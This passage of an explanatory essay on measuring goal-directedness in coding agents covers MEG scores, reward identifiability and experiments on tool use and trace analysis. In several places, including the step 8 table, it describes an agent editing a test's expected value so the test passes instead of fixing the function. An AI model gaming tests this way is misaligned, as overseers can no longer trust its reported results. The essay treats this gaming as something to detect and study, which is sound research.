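p is a predictor, s is the situation at a decision, a is the action the agent takes and n is the number of actions available. The sum covers all decisions, and E is the average over what the agent actually does. For a single decision, the predictor gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β stands for how rational the agent is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1.

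Suppose at step 7 the agent can run a diagnostic script, add another print statement, rewrite the function from scratch or stop. Under the candidate goal, the script is best and the other actions are equally poor. An agent that always runs the script is perfectly predictable, so it scores ln 1 − ln(1/4) = ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If the agent runs the script 70 per cent of the time and takes each other action 10 per cent of the time, the best predictor assigns those same probabilities, and the score is 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 + ln 4, or about 0.45. An agent that chooses at random scores 0.

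Multiplying all the values by ten does not change the score, and an agent always scores 0 for an outcome it cannot affect. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions (eight decisions with four options each allow up to 11.1 nats), so total scores are not a sound way to rank traces of different lengths. An agent that reliably does the worst thing can score as high as one that reliably does the best, because both are predictable from the same values. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the agent does worse than chance.

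Agents score lower on goals that are easier to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes pushed the agent towards it. They enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, and measured agents that behaved optimally. The score for reaching the area fell as the area grew, because reaching a target is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it when many ways of acting lead there. Debugging a project with one trivial test would therefore reveal little about whether an agent is goal-directed.

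The score also depends on which outcome the observer chooses as the goal. Any agent that always responds in the same way gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the actions it produces. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. For a coding agent, the observer has to name an outcome that the text brings about, such as a correct function or a passing test. Computing the score also requires trying other ways of acting in the same environment, so a saved trace is not enough.

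### When two goals fit the same trace

The first seven steps of the `total` trace serve both candidate goals. If both goals assign the same values to the four actions at step 7, they produce the same predictors, so any agent gets the same score for both. The same is true at every step where the goals rank the actions alike, so the totals over seven such steps are equal. A longer trace of the same kind would raise both totals equally.

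The goals differ at step 8. Suppose the agent can now repair the function, change the test's expected value, add another print statement or stop. Only the repair makes the function correct, but the repair and the changed test are equally good ways to make the test pass. The following scores are for an agent that faces this choice many times:

| What the agent does at step 8 | MEG for "make the function correct" | MEG for "make the test pass" |
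|---|---|---|
| Always repairs the function | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Does each half of the time | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| Always changes the test | 0.29 | 0.69 |

(The 0.29 arises because an agent that never repairs the function can be predicted by ascribing to it the goal of avoiding the repair. The suggested minus sign would make it −0.29.) A single repair fits both the goal of a correct function and the goal of a passing test. If the agent repairs the function every time, that favours the goal of correctness, because an agent that only wanted a passing test would have no reason to avoid editing the test. An experimenter can sharpen the contrast with a separating case, a situation in which two candidate goals lead to different actions. If the repair is laborious and the test is easy to edit, an agent that wants a passing test with little effort should edit the test, while one that wants a correct function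 should still repair the function.

Some candidate goals are harder to separate from others. One, mentioned in Section 1, is getting the user to stop asking. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the agent scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later. So if the user looks only at the test result, assuming the agent wants that result will always predict its actions at least as well as assuming it wants a satisfied user. To tell these goals apart, the experimenter has to give the agent another way to satisfy the user, such as reporting that the test itself is wrong.

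Computer scientists know this problem from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to behave in ways that earn rewards, and the inverse problem is to work out from its behaviour which rewards it is pursuing. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that a central difficulty is that several sets of preferences can lead to the same observed behaviour.

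Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that part of this ambiguity is harmless and that experiments can remove much of the rest. Doubling every reward doesn't change what an agent does, so it doesn't matter which version is the true one. An agent that values all outcomes equally might do anything, so no observation can rule it out. But two really different rewards may also make the same behaviour best in the one environment the observer has seen. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely change how actions lead to results can remove this kind of ambiguity with only a small number of further environments, which serve as separating cases.

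The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, but real agents do not. An agent's behaviour depends on both what it wants and how it plans, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot uniquely determine the two. The agent that changes 12 to 7 could be a competent planner that wants a passing test, or a poor planner that wants a correct function and has misjudged which file is at fault. Observing the agent in more environments does not settle which, because an observer can always attribute the new behaviour to a different mixture of wants and mistakes. Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle it either. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to make some assumptions about what counts as good reasoning or a sensible preference.

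This result is less discouraging for software because an experimenter can measure an agent's abilities separately, as Everitt and colleagues do, and need not treat every combination of skill and aim as equally plausible. If the agent reliably identifies faulty tests when the user asks it to, incompetence becomes an implausible explanation for the changed number. However, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that removing all ambiguity will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

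An observer must also work out what the agent believes. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two usually lets an observer predict the third. Researchers can safely assume that animals have drives such as feeding and fleeing, so they can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain. The agent could have changed the test because it wanted the test to pass and knew the function was wrong, or because it wanted correct code and believed that `total` is supposed to ignore repeated numbers.

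One remedy is to ask the agent in a separate session what the function should return for the list 2, 5, 5. The answer may not carry over to the debugging session, because Smith and colleagues note that a model's beliefs depend far more on context than a person's do. Stating the correct answer in the prompt may change what the model believes, and a model may also respond to a description of a situation by playing a role. Coding agents have an advantage over chatbots here because their actions can contradict their words. If an agent writes that the test is right and then changes the test, it is hard to attribute the change to a misunderstanding.

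### What observation cannot reach

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer who knows exactly what an agent wants might still be unable to predict its behaviour in a new environment. They assume that the agent always takes the action it expects will best serve its goal, that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it was observed, and that the observer has unlimited data from that environment.

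Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original data, 40 per cent of patients had this level naturally, and A worked for all of them and B for half. The other 60 per cent had a different level, and the data don't show how they would respond if the drug changed their blood pressure. The AI might therefore expect A to work for between 40 and 100 per cent of all patients taking the second drug, and B for between 20 and 80 per cent. In one model of the world that fits the data, A works for 80 per cent of these patients and B for 20 per cent. In another that fits equally well, A works for 40 per cent and B for 80 per cent. An observer therefore can't predict which treatment the AI will choose without knowing which model it has learned.

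The first theorem in the paper states exactly when an observer can rule out an action, which depends largely on how common the new conditions were in the old data. If 90 per cent of the patients had already had the relevant blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the AI would have to expect treatment A to succeed at least 90 per cent of the time and treatment B at most 55 per cent, so the observer could rule out B. Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the possibilities. But if the agent knows that something has changed and the observer has no idea what the agent thinks has changed, the observer can't rule out any action from the agent's past behaviour.

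Bellot and colleagues then drop the assumption that the observer knows the goal. The AI may have learned to pursue a stand-in that usually goes along with health, just as a passing test usually goes along with a correct function. If observers don't know how closely the stand-in is linked to health, they again can't rule anything out. If they know that the stand-in is present at least 90 per cent of the time when the patient is healthy, they can set some limits on what the AI might prefer, but these are wider than before.

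For a coding agent, this means that a thousand clean repairs in projects with sound tests may reveal little about how it will act in a project where the tests are wrong. The proofs rule out confident predictions, based on past observation, about untried conditions that differ enough from those already observed. Someone could still run the agent on the new project in a sandbox and watch what it does.

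### Does a measure of goals depend on who is measuring?

Rajcic and Søgaard think the problems are more fundamental than missing data. They first consider a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is indistinguishable from one that is looking for cheese, and MEG is 0 for both. They argue that because 0 is also the highest possible score in this grid, all behaviours count as equally directed towards cheese.

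MacDermott and colleagues have a fair answer. They interpret the score as the evidence that a set of outcomes provides, so a lack of evidence does not prove that the goal is absent. An experimenter can put cheese in the grid and measure again. But the objection does expose a gap. A coding agent that wrongly believes a sound function contains a bug may search for it purposefully, and a score based on the function's actual state will not detect this. To detect it, the observer would have to calculate the score from the agent's beliefs, which are uncertain for the reasons Smith and colleagues give.

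The next objection is about how finely to specify a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how a measure could distinguish a tennis player who wants to win a match from one who wants to win it within a certain number of minutes. One can always add another condition to a description of a goal, and there is no obvious place to stop. A separating case can test any single condition. For `total`, the experimenter can add a list with negative numbers and see whether the agent makes the function work for those too. No finite series of experiments will test all conditions, but people's goals are not fully specified either. In an example from Smith and colleagues, someone believes that they left a keycard at home, but there may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Similarly, an agent may have the goal of fixing the function without there being any fact about whether this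 includes lists of a billion numbers.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MacDermott and colleagues model only one decision-maker, in an environment that does not reason about it. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Calculations that account for this mutual reasoning grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The same problem can arise in software when one agent writes code and another reviews it. An experimenter can avoid part of the problem by fixing how the reviewer responds, so that the reviewer becomes part of the environment and only the first agent's choices vary. The result then describes how the first agent behaves with that reviewer, and the agent might behave differently with a reviewer that adapts.

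Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these difficulties that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the observer's model and does not reveal an underlying property of the system. They are right that the model matters. Orseau and colleagues classified the triangle that turned at walls as a device partly because the only goals on their list were balloons. They mention that someone might describe the triangle as wanting to avoid walls, but they did not test that goal in their calculation.

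A measure can depend on a model without being arbitrary. A train's speed depends on whether it is measured from the platform or from another train, but everyone who measures it from the platform gets the same answer. A measure would be arbitrary if observers could get any result they liked and nothing could show that one of them had chosen badly. Goal ascriptions can be tested, because observers can use them to make predictions that may fail. Before the agent runs on a new set of bugs, two observers can each write down the goals it might have and the actions they would expect from each goal. If only one of them has included "make the test pass", a few projects with faulty tests may show which list was better.

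Differences in starting assumptions also shrink as evidence accumulates. With the earlier figures, an observer who starts at 0.5 and one who starts at 0.2 will reach 0.997 and 0.988 after three independent skipped checks. But they share those figures, so if both have underestimated how well habit can explain the skipped checks, both will be wrong. More observations of the same kind will not expose that mistake, but testing new predictions can.

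Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them and apply them in suitable settings. They propose observing agents in realistic simulations and recording features such as persistence, without first deciding what the agents' goals are. This might reveal a goal that nobody had thought to list, but somebody still has to decide which situations to simulate. A simulation in which every test is correct might never show whether an agent's goal is to fix the function or only to pass the test.

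## Experiments on whether agents gather information because they need it

An agent that gathers information to reach a goal should gather more when it is uncertain and less when it already has the answer. Several research groups tested this in 2025 and 2026, some with toy blocks and others with real bugs.

### Measuring blocks

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their score compares how well a model did with how well it could have done:

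GD = (actual return − random return) ÷ (capability-limited return − random return)

The return is the total reward on a task, averaged over many attempts. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. A model's towers average 17 cm, towers of randomly chosen blocks average 14 cm, and a model that fully used its ability to measure blocks would average 18 cm. The score is (17 − 14) ÷ (18 − 14) = 0.75, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is full use of the model's abilities.

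The denominator is meant to separate effort from skill. A model that measures badly even when it tries can build mediocre towers and still score 1. An earlier paper, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn, 2024), counted competence as part of goal-directedness because an incompetent agent with bad goals does less harm. That definition makes sense for estimating danger, but it would make a weak programmer look like one who did not care about the bug.

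To estimate the capability-limited return, Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the parts of the task separately. For the tower, they asked the model for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran a simulation 10,000 times. Each run added errors of that size to the true heights, picked the two blocks that appeared tallest and recorded their true combined height.

The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. Models could take any number of measurements. If two blocks are 8 and 8.5 cm tall, the shorter one will seem taller about one time in three when each is measured once, and about one time in ten when nine measurements of each are averaged.

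In another task, the models knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a harder version, they had to build the towers while the environment replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted a Wikipedia excerpt as a distraction. A combined task also required them to measure the blocks. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using three, four and five blocks and 30 random seeds for each task.

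Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most of them then built worse towers than they could have, given how well they could measure. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

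The length of the conversation alone does not explain the shortfall. Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts of the task one at a time within a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves. The models may have fallen short because they had more than one goal. Training may have rewarded short answers and quick finishes, in which case a model that stopped measuring early was giving up accuracy to finish sooner. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model with a low score pursued that goal weakly but may have had others.

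Two further tests looked at effort more directly. In one, a tower of up to 15 blocks fell when it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models with higher scores on the main tasks also tended to rebuild more, except for the Gemini models. In the other, Everitt and colleagues counted how often models measured a block when that was their only task. Some weaker models fell into the loops mentioned earlier, so the researchers compared medians instead of averages. A loop could also be mistaken for persistence in the tower test, because rebuilding is repetitive too.

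They also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The encouragement improved its towers and the discouragement made them worse, but even the encouraged model fell far short of its abilities. The discouraging prompt resembles the outcome devaluation experiments with rats. But it also implies that the model should try less hard, so the model could have built worse towers because it was obeying the prompt.

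Newer models have since replaced all eight models. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but excluded them because these models often made up the environment's responses. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps of a task and then mostly moved around. Both an agent that needed the information and one that always begins by looking around would behave this way. Telling them apart requires knowing how much the information helps in each case.

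### Optional tools for finding a bug

Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (October 2026) measured this for debugging in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* They planted 610 faults, each altering one expression on one line, in 144 short Python programs. They then rewrote the faulty programs in five ways that don't change what a program does, such as renaming the variables or wrapping a condition in two negations. This produced 3,022 transformed programs. The agent had to name the faulty line but not repair it.

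The models were Luna 6 and Sol 6.1 from OpenAI, and Qwen 3.8, whose weights anyone can download. Each model examined each program twice in each of three settings, which makes 65,376 runs. In the first setting it had only the code and a description of what the program should do. In the second it could also write and run short scripts, or step through the program in an interactive debugger, if it chose to. The third setting offered the same tools and added two sentences that encouraged the model to use them. The results for the transformed programs were:

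| | Luna 6 | Sol 6.1 | Qwen 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct line, no tools | 96.7% | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| Correct line, optional tools | 98.2% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Correct line, encouraged tools | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Runs with any tool use, optional | 12.1% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| Runs with debugger use, optional | 0.3% | 0.2% | 6.2% |
| Runs with debugger use, encouraged | 100% | 100% | 41.7% |

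The best evidence that an agent gathers information because it needs it comes from Qwen, which made more diagnostic runs on programs where tools improved its accuracy more. For each program, Daxerer and colleagues calculated how much more accurate Qwen was when it was encouraged to use tools than when it had none. They also ranked the programs by how many diagnostic runs Qwen made when the tools were optional. The gain in accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points from the bottom of the ranking to the top (95 per cent confidence interval 3.2 to 7.5). On the original programs, it rose by only 1.9 points, and the interval included zero.

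But Qwen used a tool in almost every run, so its decision to use one looks routine. The number of diagnostic runs, about two on average, did vary with need, but Qwen may also run more scripts on code that merely looks complicated. Daxerer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might use a tool for such a reason. Their programs could be used to check this. One kind of rewriting made programs about five times as long by adding irrelevant code, yet hardly affected accuracy. Another restructured the loops and conditions, which added less code but caused more errors. If Qwen made more diagnostic runs on the restructured programs than on the padded ones, it was responding to more than length.

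Sol made diagnostic runs without the debugger in 98.4 per cent of cases and became no more accurate. This could be habit or inexpensive double-checking. Giving Sol optional tools raised its cost from $3.41 to $5.30 per 1,000 runs, an increase of about a fifth of a cent per run. Without tools, it named the wrong line about once in 1,000 runs. If the diagnostic runs had caught every such mistake, they would have paid for themselves whenever a mistake cost more than about $1.90, and a wrong line could easily waste that much of a programmer's time. Sol had no information beforehand showing that the checks would make no difference.

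Still, Sol's checking does not suggest that it weighed the benefits of each check against the drawbacks. It made diagnostic runs on 86.7 per cent of the original programs and 98.4 per cent of the transformed ones, although its error rate without tools was the same for both. An experimenter could test this by seeing whether Sol checked less when each run was penalized, or when it was told that mistakes would not be. Unnecessary checks can do harm. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that four of seven models made redundant tool calls and performed worse.

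Luna's result is the hardest of the three to explain. Luna used no tool in 87.9 per cent of runs on the transformed programs, yet was 1.5 points more accurate when tools were available. The evidence only partly supports the obvious explanation that it saved its diagnostic runs for the hard cases. When Daxerer and colleagues divided up the gain afterwards, runs with diagnostic scripts accounted for 0.7 points and runs with no tool use for another 0.7.

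Luna can hardly have gained information from tools it did not use. The difference between the groups may instead reflect which runs ended up in each. Suppose Luna reads the same program twice and finds the fault with confidence the first time but not the second. If it uses a tool only the second time, the runs in which it used no tools will be the ones that were already going well, so they will look better than Luna's average without tools. Daxerer and colleagues warn about this kind of selection, and add that extra turns with the model can improve accuracy by themselves.

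Where the tools helped, the reason was often clear. Luna's accuracy fell most on programs with restructured loops and doubly negated conditions, and in 71 per cent of its new errors there, Luna blamed a doubly negated condition that was correct. A condition such as `not (not x > 3)` looks suspicious to a reader who expects exactly one planted bug, but running the program corrects the misreading by showing that the condition works as it should.

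The third setting shows how easily a prompt can change what a trace looks like. The prompt's main sentence was "Actively use the probe and debugger tools to gather runtime evidence before deciding." (A "probe" here is a diagnostic run.) Luna went from almost never opening the debugger to using it in every run, with an average of 12.5 debugger actions per run. It processed about 17 times as much text as with optional tools and gained 0.6 points. Sol also switched to using the debugger in every run and gained nothing. Only two sentences of the prompt had changed, and the models and the task were the same as before, but someone who saw only these traces, full of breakpoints and inspected variables, might conclude that the models were unusually determined to find the fault.

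These programs were easy for current models to read. The original solutions had a median length of 8 to 19 lines, depending on difficulty, and came with precise descriptions. In a large project, the cause of a fault may be several files away from the symptom and the description may be vague, so an agent may need to run the code much more.

### Debuggers and test runs in larger projects

Yuan, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *debug-gym*, gave agents real bugs from SWE-bench-Lite, a set of 300 reported problems in public Python projects. Some agents could only read, rewrite and test the code. Others also had Python's interactive debugger from the start, and others received it only after their fifth attempt at a rewrite. The success rates were:

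| Model | No debugger | Debugger from the start | Debugger after fifth rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |

The debugger made a large difference to three of these models, all now superseded, but having it available from the start did not help GPT-4o. On short programming exercises, it had little effect on any model. Yuan and colleagues suspected that agents issued debugger commands without a clear strategy on these exercises.

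GPT-4o did better when the scaffold gave it the debugger late, which suggests that the debugger's information was useful once simpler attempts had failed. But because the scaffold chose the timing, the result does not show whether GPT-4o could tell when a debugger would be useful. Individual traces are sometimes more revealing. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the debugger to check the behaviour that its next edit changed. A test expected a shopping cart to total 10.23, and the exact sum was 10.225. The model looked at how Python rounds that number, checked whether the result equalled 10.23, and then rewrote the rounding.

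Test runs are a more common source of information than debuggers. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when agents work without test runs. Three agents attempted 200 SWE-bench problems under each of five conditions, ranging from no running of project code to unlimited running, for a total of 3,000 attempts. The two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, solved on average only 1.25 percentage points more problems with unlimited running than with none.

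Each comparison used 100 problems, so the experiment could have missed a difference of several points. Results on individual problems also changed more than the average suggests. Across all three agents, 29 problems went from failure to success when the agent could run code, while 24 went from success to failure. Running code may therefore have mattered a good deal on particular problems, although some of these changes are probably just variation between runs.

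Lin and colleagues also found that, when the agents could run code without limit, Claude Code changed its code after a test run in 67.5 per cent of problems and Codex in only 31 per cent. Many of the runs confirmed a repair that was already right, and others confirmed one that was wrong. On problems that an agent failed both with and without running code, every repair that Codex had tested for itself passed at least one of its own tests, as did 81 per cent of those that Claude Code had tested. The agents had gathered information in these cases, but from tests that did not expose the fault.

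A check may be useful even if its result doesn't change what the agent does. In the `total` example, the agent's last step is to rerun the test, which passes. If the test had failed, the agent might have gone back to the function. The passing run doesn't show whether it would have, so an experimenter has to change the result and observe what the agent does next.

### Changing what the agent sees

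*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of this kind for agents that search for objects and move them around in text-based simulated worlds. The experimenters edit what the agent sees so that the right next action changes. They can add the object to a place where it was missing, remove it from a place where the agent was about to pick it up, or report that "Nothing happens" after an action that worked. In another test, they blank out every observation but leave the list of permitted actions. An agent that still succeeds must get its information from the list, since a command such as "take the apple" appears there only when an apple is within reach.

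Coding agents present the same difficulty. An agent may add a print statement, read the output and make the right edit even though it had already found the bug by reading the code. Daxerer and colleagues found that models could locate nearly all the bugs in short programs without seeing any output, so this is a serious possibility for such programs. An experimenter who alters the printed values should therefore use a bug that can't be found from the source code alone.

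Interpreting these experiments also requires knowing whether the tool ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) replaces one argument of an agent's first tool call and tracks what changes afterward. The replacement had no effect for two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. But Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely ran the tools, and GPT-4o-mini mostly produced invalid calls, so neither result shows that a model looked at a tool's output and ignored it.

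*SWE-Touch* (2026) tests a situation closer to ordinary programming, in which a user edits the code while the agent is working on it. Some of these edits conflict with the repair. The agent can remove or replace the user's edit, build on it, or inspect it without doing either. Across nine models, those that challenged the edits more often tended to have smaller drops in success rate (the rank correlation was 0.80). The number of files an agent read and tests it ran after an edit poorly predicted whether it would act against the edit. Traces can therefore mislead, since an agent can investigate a change at length and then leave it in place. However, an agent that keeps the edit may have noticed the problem and deferred to the user.

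Other experimenters add information that should change what an agent does. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solutions in 79 to 81 per cent of runs but used them in only 37 to 50 per cent. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, agents read about a command that returns the full solution in over 90 per cent of attempts but used it in fewer than 7 per cent.

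Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents look for the information they expect and seldom revise their plans when they find something else. If so, much of the exploration in a trace has little influence on the agent's later steps. But a command that reveals the answer also looks like a way to cheat, and a model trained to avoid shortcuts might deliberately avoid using it. Planting a legitimate clue, such as a colleague's note that names the faulty line, would remove this ambiguity.

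In the most demanding test, gathering information can be harmful. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) uses 60 short puzzles in which an agent can travel back in time once to change something. In one puzzle, a dance troupe needs a dragon's head that somebody probably forgot to load onto a van, and the agent can go back and load it. Before travelling, the agent can look at some records, including a notice of where the troupe should gather, which it needs, and a photograph that shows whether the head was left behind.

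Under one rule, reading is harmless. Under the other, anything the agent has read becomes fixed, so an agent that has seen the head in the photograph can no longer load it. Reading the photograph then lowers the best possible chance of success from 100 to 30 per cent. An agent that gathers information because it needs it should read the notice under both rules and avoid the photograph under the second. Across the 30 puzzles with such a trap, the models read the harmful record this often:

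| Model | When reading is harmless | When reading does harm | Harmful, with a note on each record saying what reading it makes unchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 0% |

DeepSeek Flash behaved much as a goal-directed agent should. Sonnet read the record more often when doing so did harm. The models understood the rule, because after reading the record Haiku and Luna almost never attempted the change it had ruled out, and Sonnet usually said the attempt would fail. In one puzzle, Haiku worked out that travelling at once would succeed 60 per cent of the time. It had the figures to see that reading the record first would halve its chances, but it read the record without comparing the two options.

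Adding one sentence saying that reading a record can make some changes impossible removed between a third and a half of these mistakes for Haiku, Luna and Sonnet. Repeating the reminder under every record lowered the mistake rate to 3 per cent for Haiku, 6 for Luna and 1 for Sonnet, about as low as with the notes that spelled out what each record made unchangeable. The models still opened the records they needed in at least 95 per cent of runs, so they had not simply become reluctant to read. Zhang concludes that the models can work out which changes reading a record will prevent, but do so reliably only when reminded.

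Luna, the model that left Daxerer and colleagues' tools alone in most runs, often read a record in Zhang's puzzles that could only hurt its performance. Its restraint with the tools may therefore not have reflected a judgement that they weren't worth using. The time-travel rule is artificial, but programmers face similar choices. For example, restarting a frozen program to add a print statement may erase the state that would have explained why it froze.

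### When a correct answer serves every goal

An agent's reasons for gathering information include what it intends to do with that information, but most of these experiments leave little room for more than one purpose. Everitt and colleagues state the goal in the prompt and score only progress towards that goal. A reader who commented on Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn's post made the general objection that such tests mostly show how effectively a model pursues a goal it has just been given. Daxerer and colleagues hide the tests from the agent and ask only for a line number. Yuan and colleagues let agents read the tests but not edit them, so that agents cannot pass by changing or deleting them.

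In the `total` example, this would rule out the second ending, and an agent with either goal would then need the same diagnostic runs and the same repair. Qwen's extra runs on harder programs are therefore some evidence that it was looking for the fault, but they don't show what it would have done if it could have edited the test.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) introduces FixedBench, a benchmark that could distinguish between some of these goals. An agent may receive a report of a bug that somebody has already fixed. An agent whose goal is working code should investigate, find nothing wrong and leave the code alone, while one whose goal is to hand in a change will edit the code anyway. Both may investigate in the same way until they learn that no repair is necessary.

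Sometimes the missing information is about the user. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had changed some code in Django, a framework for building websites, until only one test still failed. That test required the old behaviour, which the user's request was meant to remove. The agent went back and forth over whether its instructions allowed it to update the test. It then ran one group of tests 22 times and another test 18 times without changing the code again, although more test runs could not show what the user would accept. It continued until it had used up its permitted steps.

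## What large collections of coding-agent traces show

The experiments in the last section used tasks that researchers had designed for them. Coding agents also produce traces when people benchmark them or use them for real work, and several groups have begun to analyse thousands of these traces. Such collections show what agents usually do on realistic tasks, but finding out why agents do it is much harder.

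### From commands to countable actions

A collection of 100,000 traces is too large for anyone to read, so researchers write rules that sort commands into types. These rules must handle scaffolds that record the same act in different ways. For example, one agent may change a file with a built-in editing tool and another with a short Python script. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, use a program that assigns each tool call to one of ten main types, such as searching, reading a file, changing a file or running a test. For a change, the program also records whether the file was a test file and whether the agent created, edited or deleted something.

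These labels leave out much of what matters in the `total` trace. The agent added a print statement in step 3, tried a repair in step 4, undid it in step 6 and later made the final repair, and all four are labelled "changed a file". The diagnostic script in step 7 touches no project file, so it would probably go in a leftover category. With these labels, the two endings differ only in the note about which kind of file the agent changed.

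That note is one of the less reliable labels. Badertdinov and Golubev had six language models label 500 actions and used a label as the reference when at least five models gave the same one. Their program matched the reference for 82.4 per cent of the main types, 77.0 per cent of the file kinds and 68.8 per cent of the kinds of change. Correct labels can also mislead. The program counts a run as verified if a test passes after the last change to a file that isn't a test. The second ending counts as verified because the test passes after the agent deletes the print statement.

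Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, also label the outcome of each action. An edit "survived" if it is still there at the end, and was "reverted" if a later edit to the same file overwrote it. They call the share of actions that failed or were reverted the harmful ratio. The print statement in step 3 would probably count towards it, because the agent deleted the line once it had served its purpose. Shu and colleagues say that the labels describe what happened, not whether the action was correct.

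A richer vocabulary might keep more of the meaning. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, built a codebook of 10 actions (among them planning, evaluating and reflecting), 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. They drew it from 565 descriptions of agents in research papers, and a language model applies it to quotations from a trace. They measured how well labellers agreed using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

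| Who labelled | Actions | Sub-actions | Finest categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with each other (90 quotations) | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| A person, compared with each of three models (36 quotations) | 0.66–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.27–0.33 |
| Three models, compared with each other (523 passages) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

People agree well on the broad actions but poorly on the finest categories. Only the finest categories separate diagnosing a failure from simply correcting a step, and a judgement about purpose needs that kind of distinction. The models' labels for these categories agree with each other far more than people's do. The samples differ, and the last row covers only passages that all three models had picked out, but the gap suggests that models share labelling conventions that people do not. If so, the six models that Badertdinov and Golubev used could agree on a wrong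 label, a possibility they acknowledge.

The labels used for an agent's steps can bring in assumptions about purpose. Gao and colleagues note that research papers may describe what an agent is designed to do, so the label "reflecting" may describe what a designer hoped for more than what happened in the run. They warn against treating a profile built from these labels as ground truth. Zhuo and Liu (2026), in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, describe two opposite mistakes in reading traces. One is to count tool calls so mechanically that no behaviour emerges, and the other is to see a motive in every move, which explains nothing.

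### Similar success, different steps

Badertdinov and Golubev applied their program to 143,209 traces of agents working on real software problems. The traces came from 125 configurations, each a particular combination of model, scaffold and settings. Among these they found 60 pairs that used the same scaffold with different models and whose solve rates were within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 shared tasks. They compared each pair on six measures:

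- the number of actions
- the share of actions spent exploring and reading
- the number of edits to files other than tests
- the number of test runs
- the number of times the agent repeated a failed action straight away
- the number of actions after the last successful edit or passing test

All 60 pairs differed on at least two measures, and 58 differed on at least three. To see how much of this could be chance, Badertdinov and Golubev split each configuration's repeated runs of the same tasks into halves and compared them. The halves differed on at least two measures 6.4 per cent of the time and on at least three 0.8 per cent.

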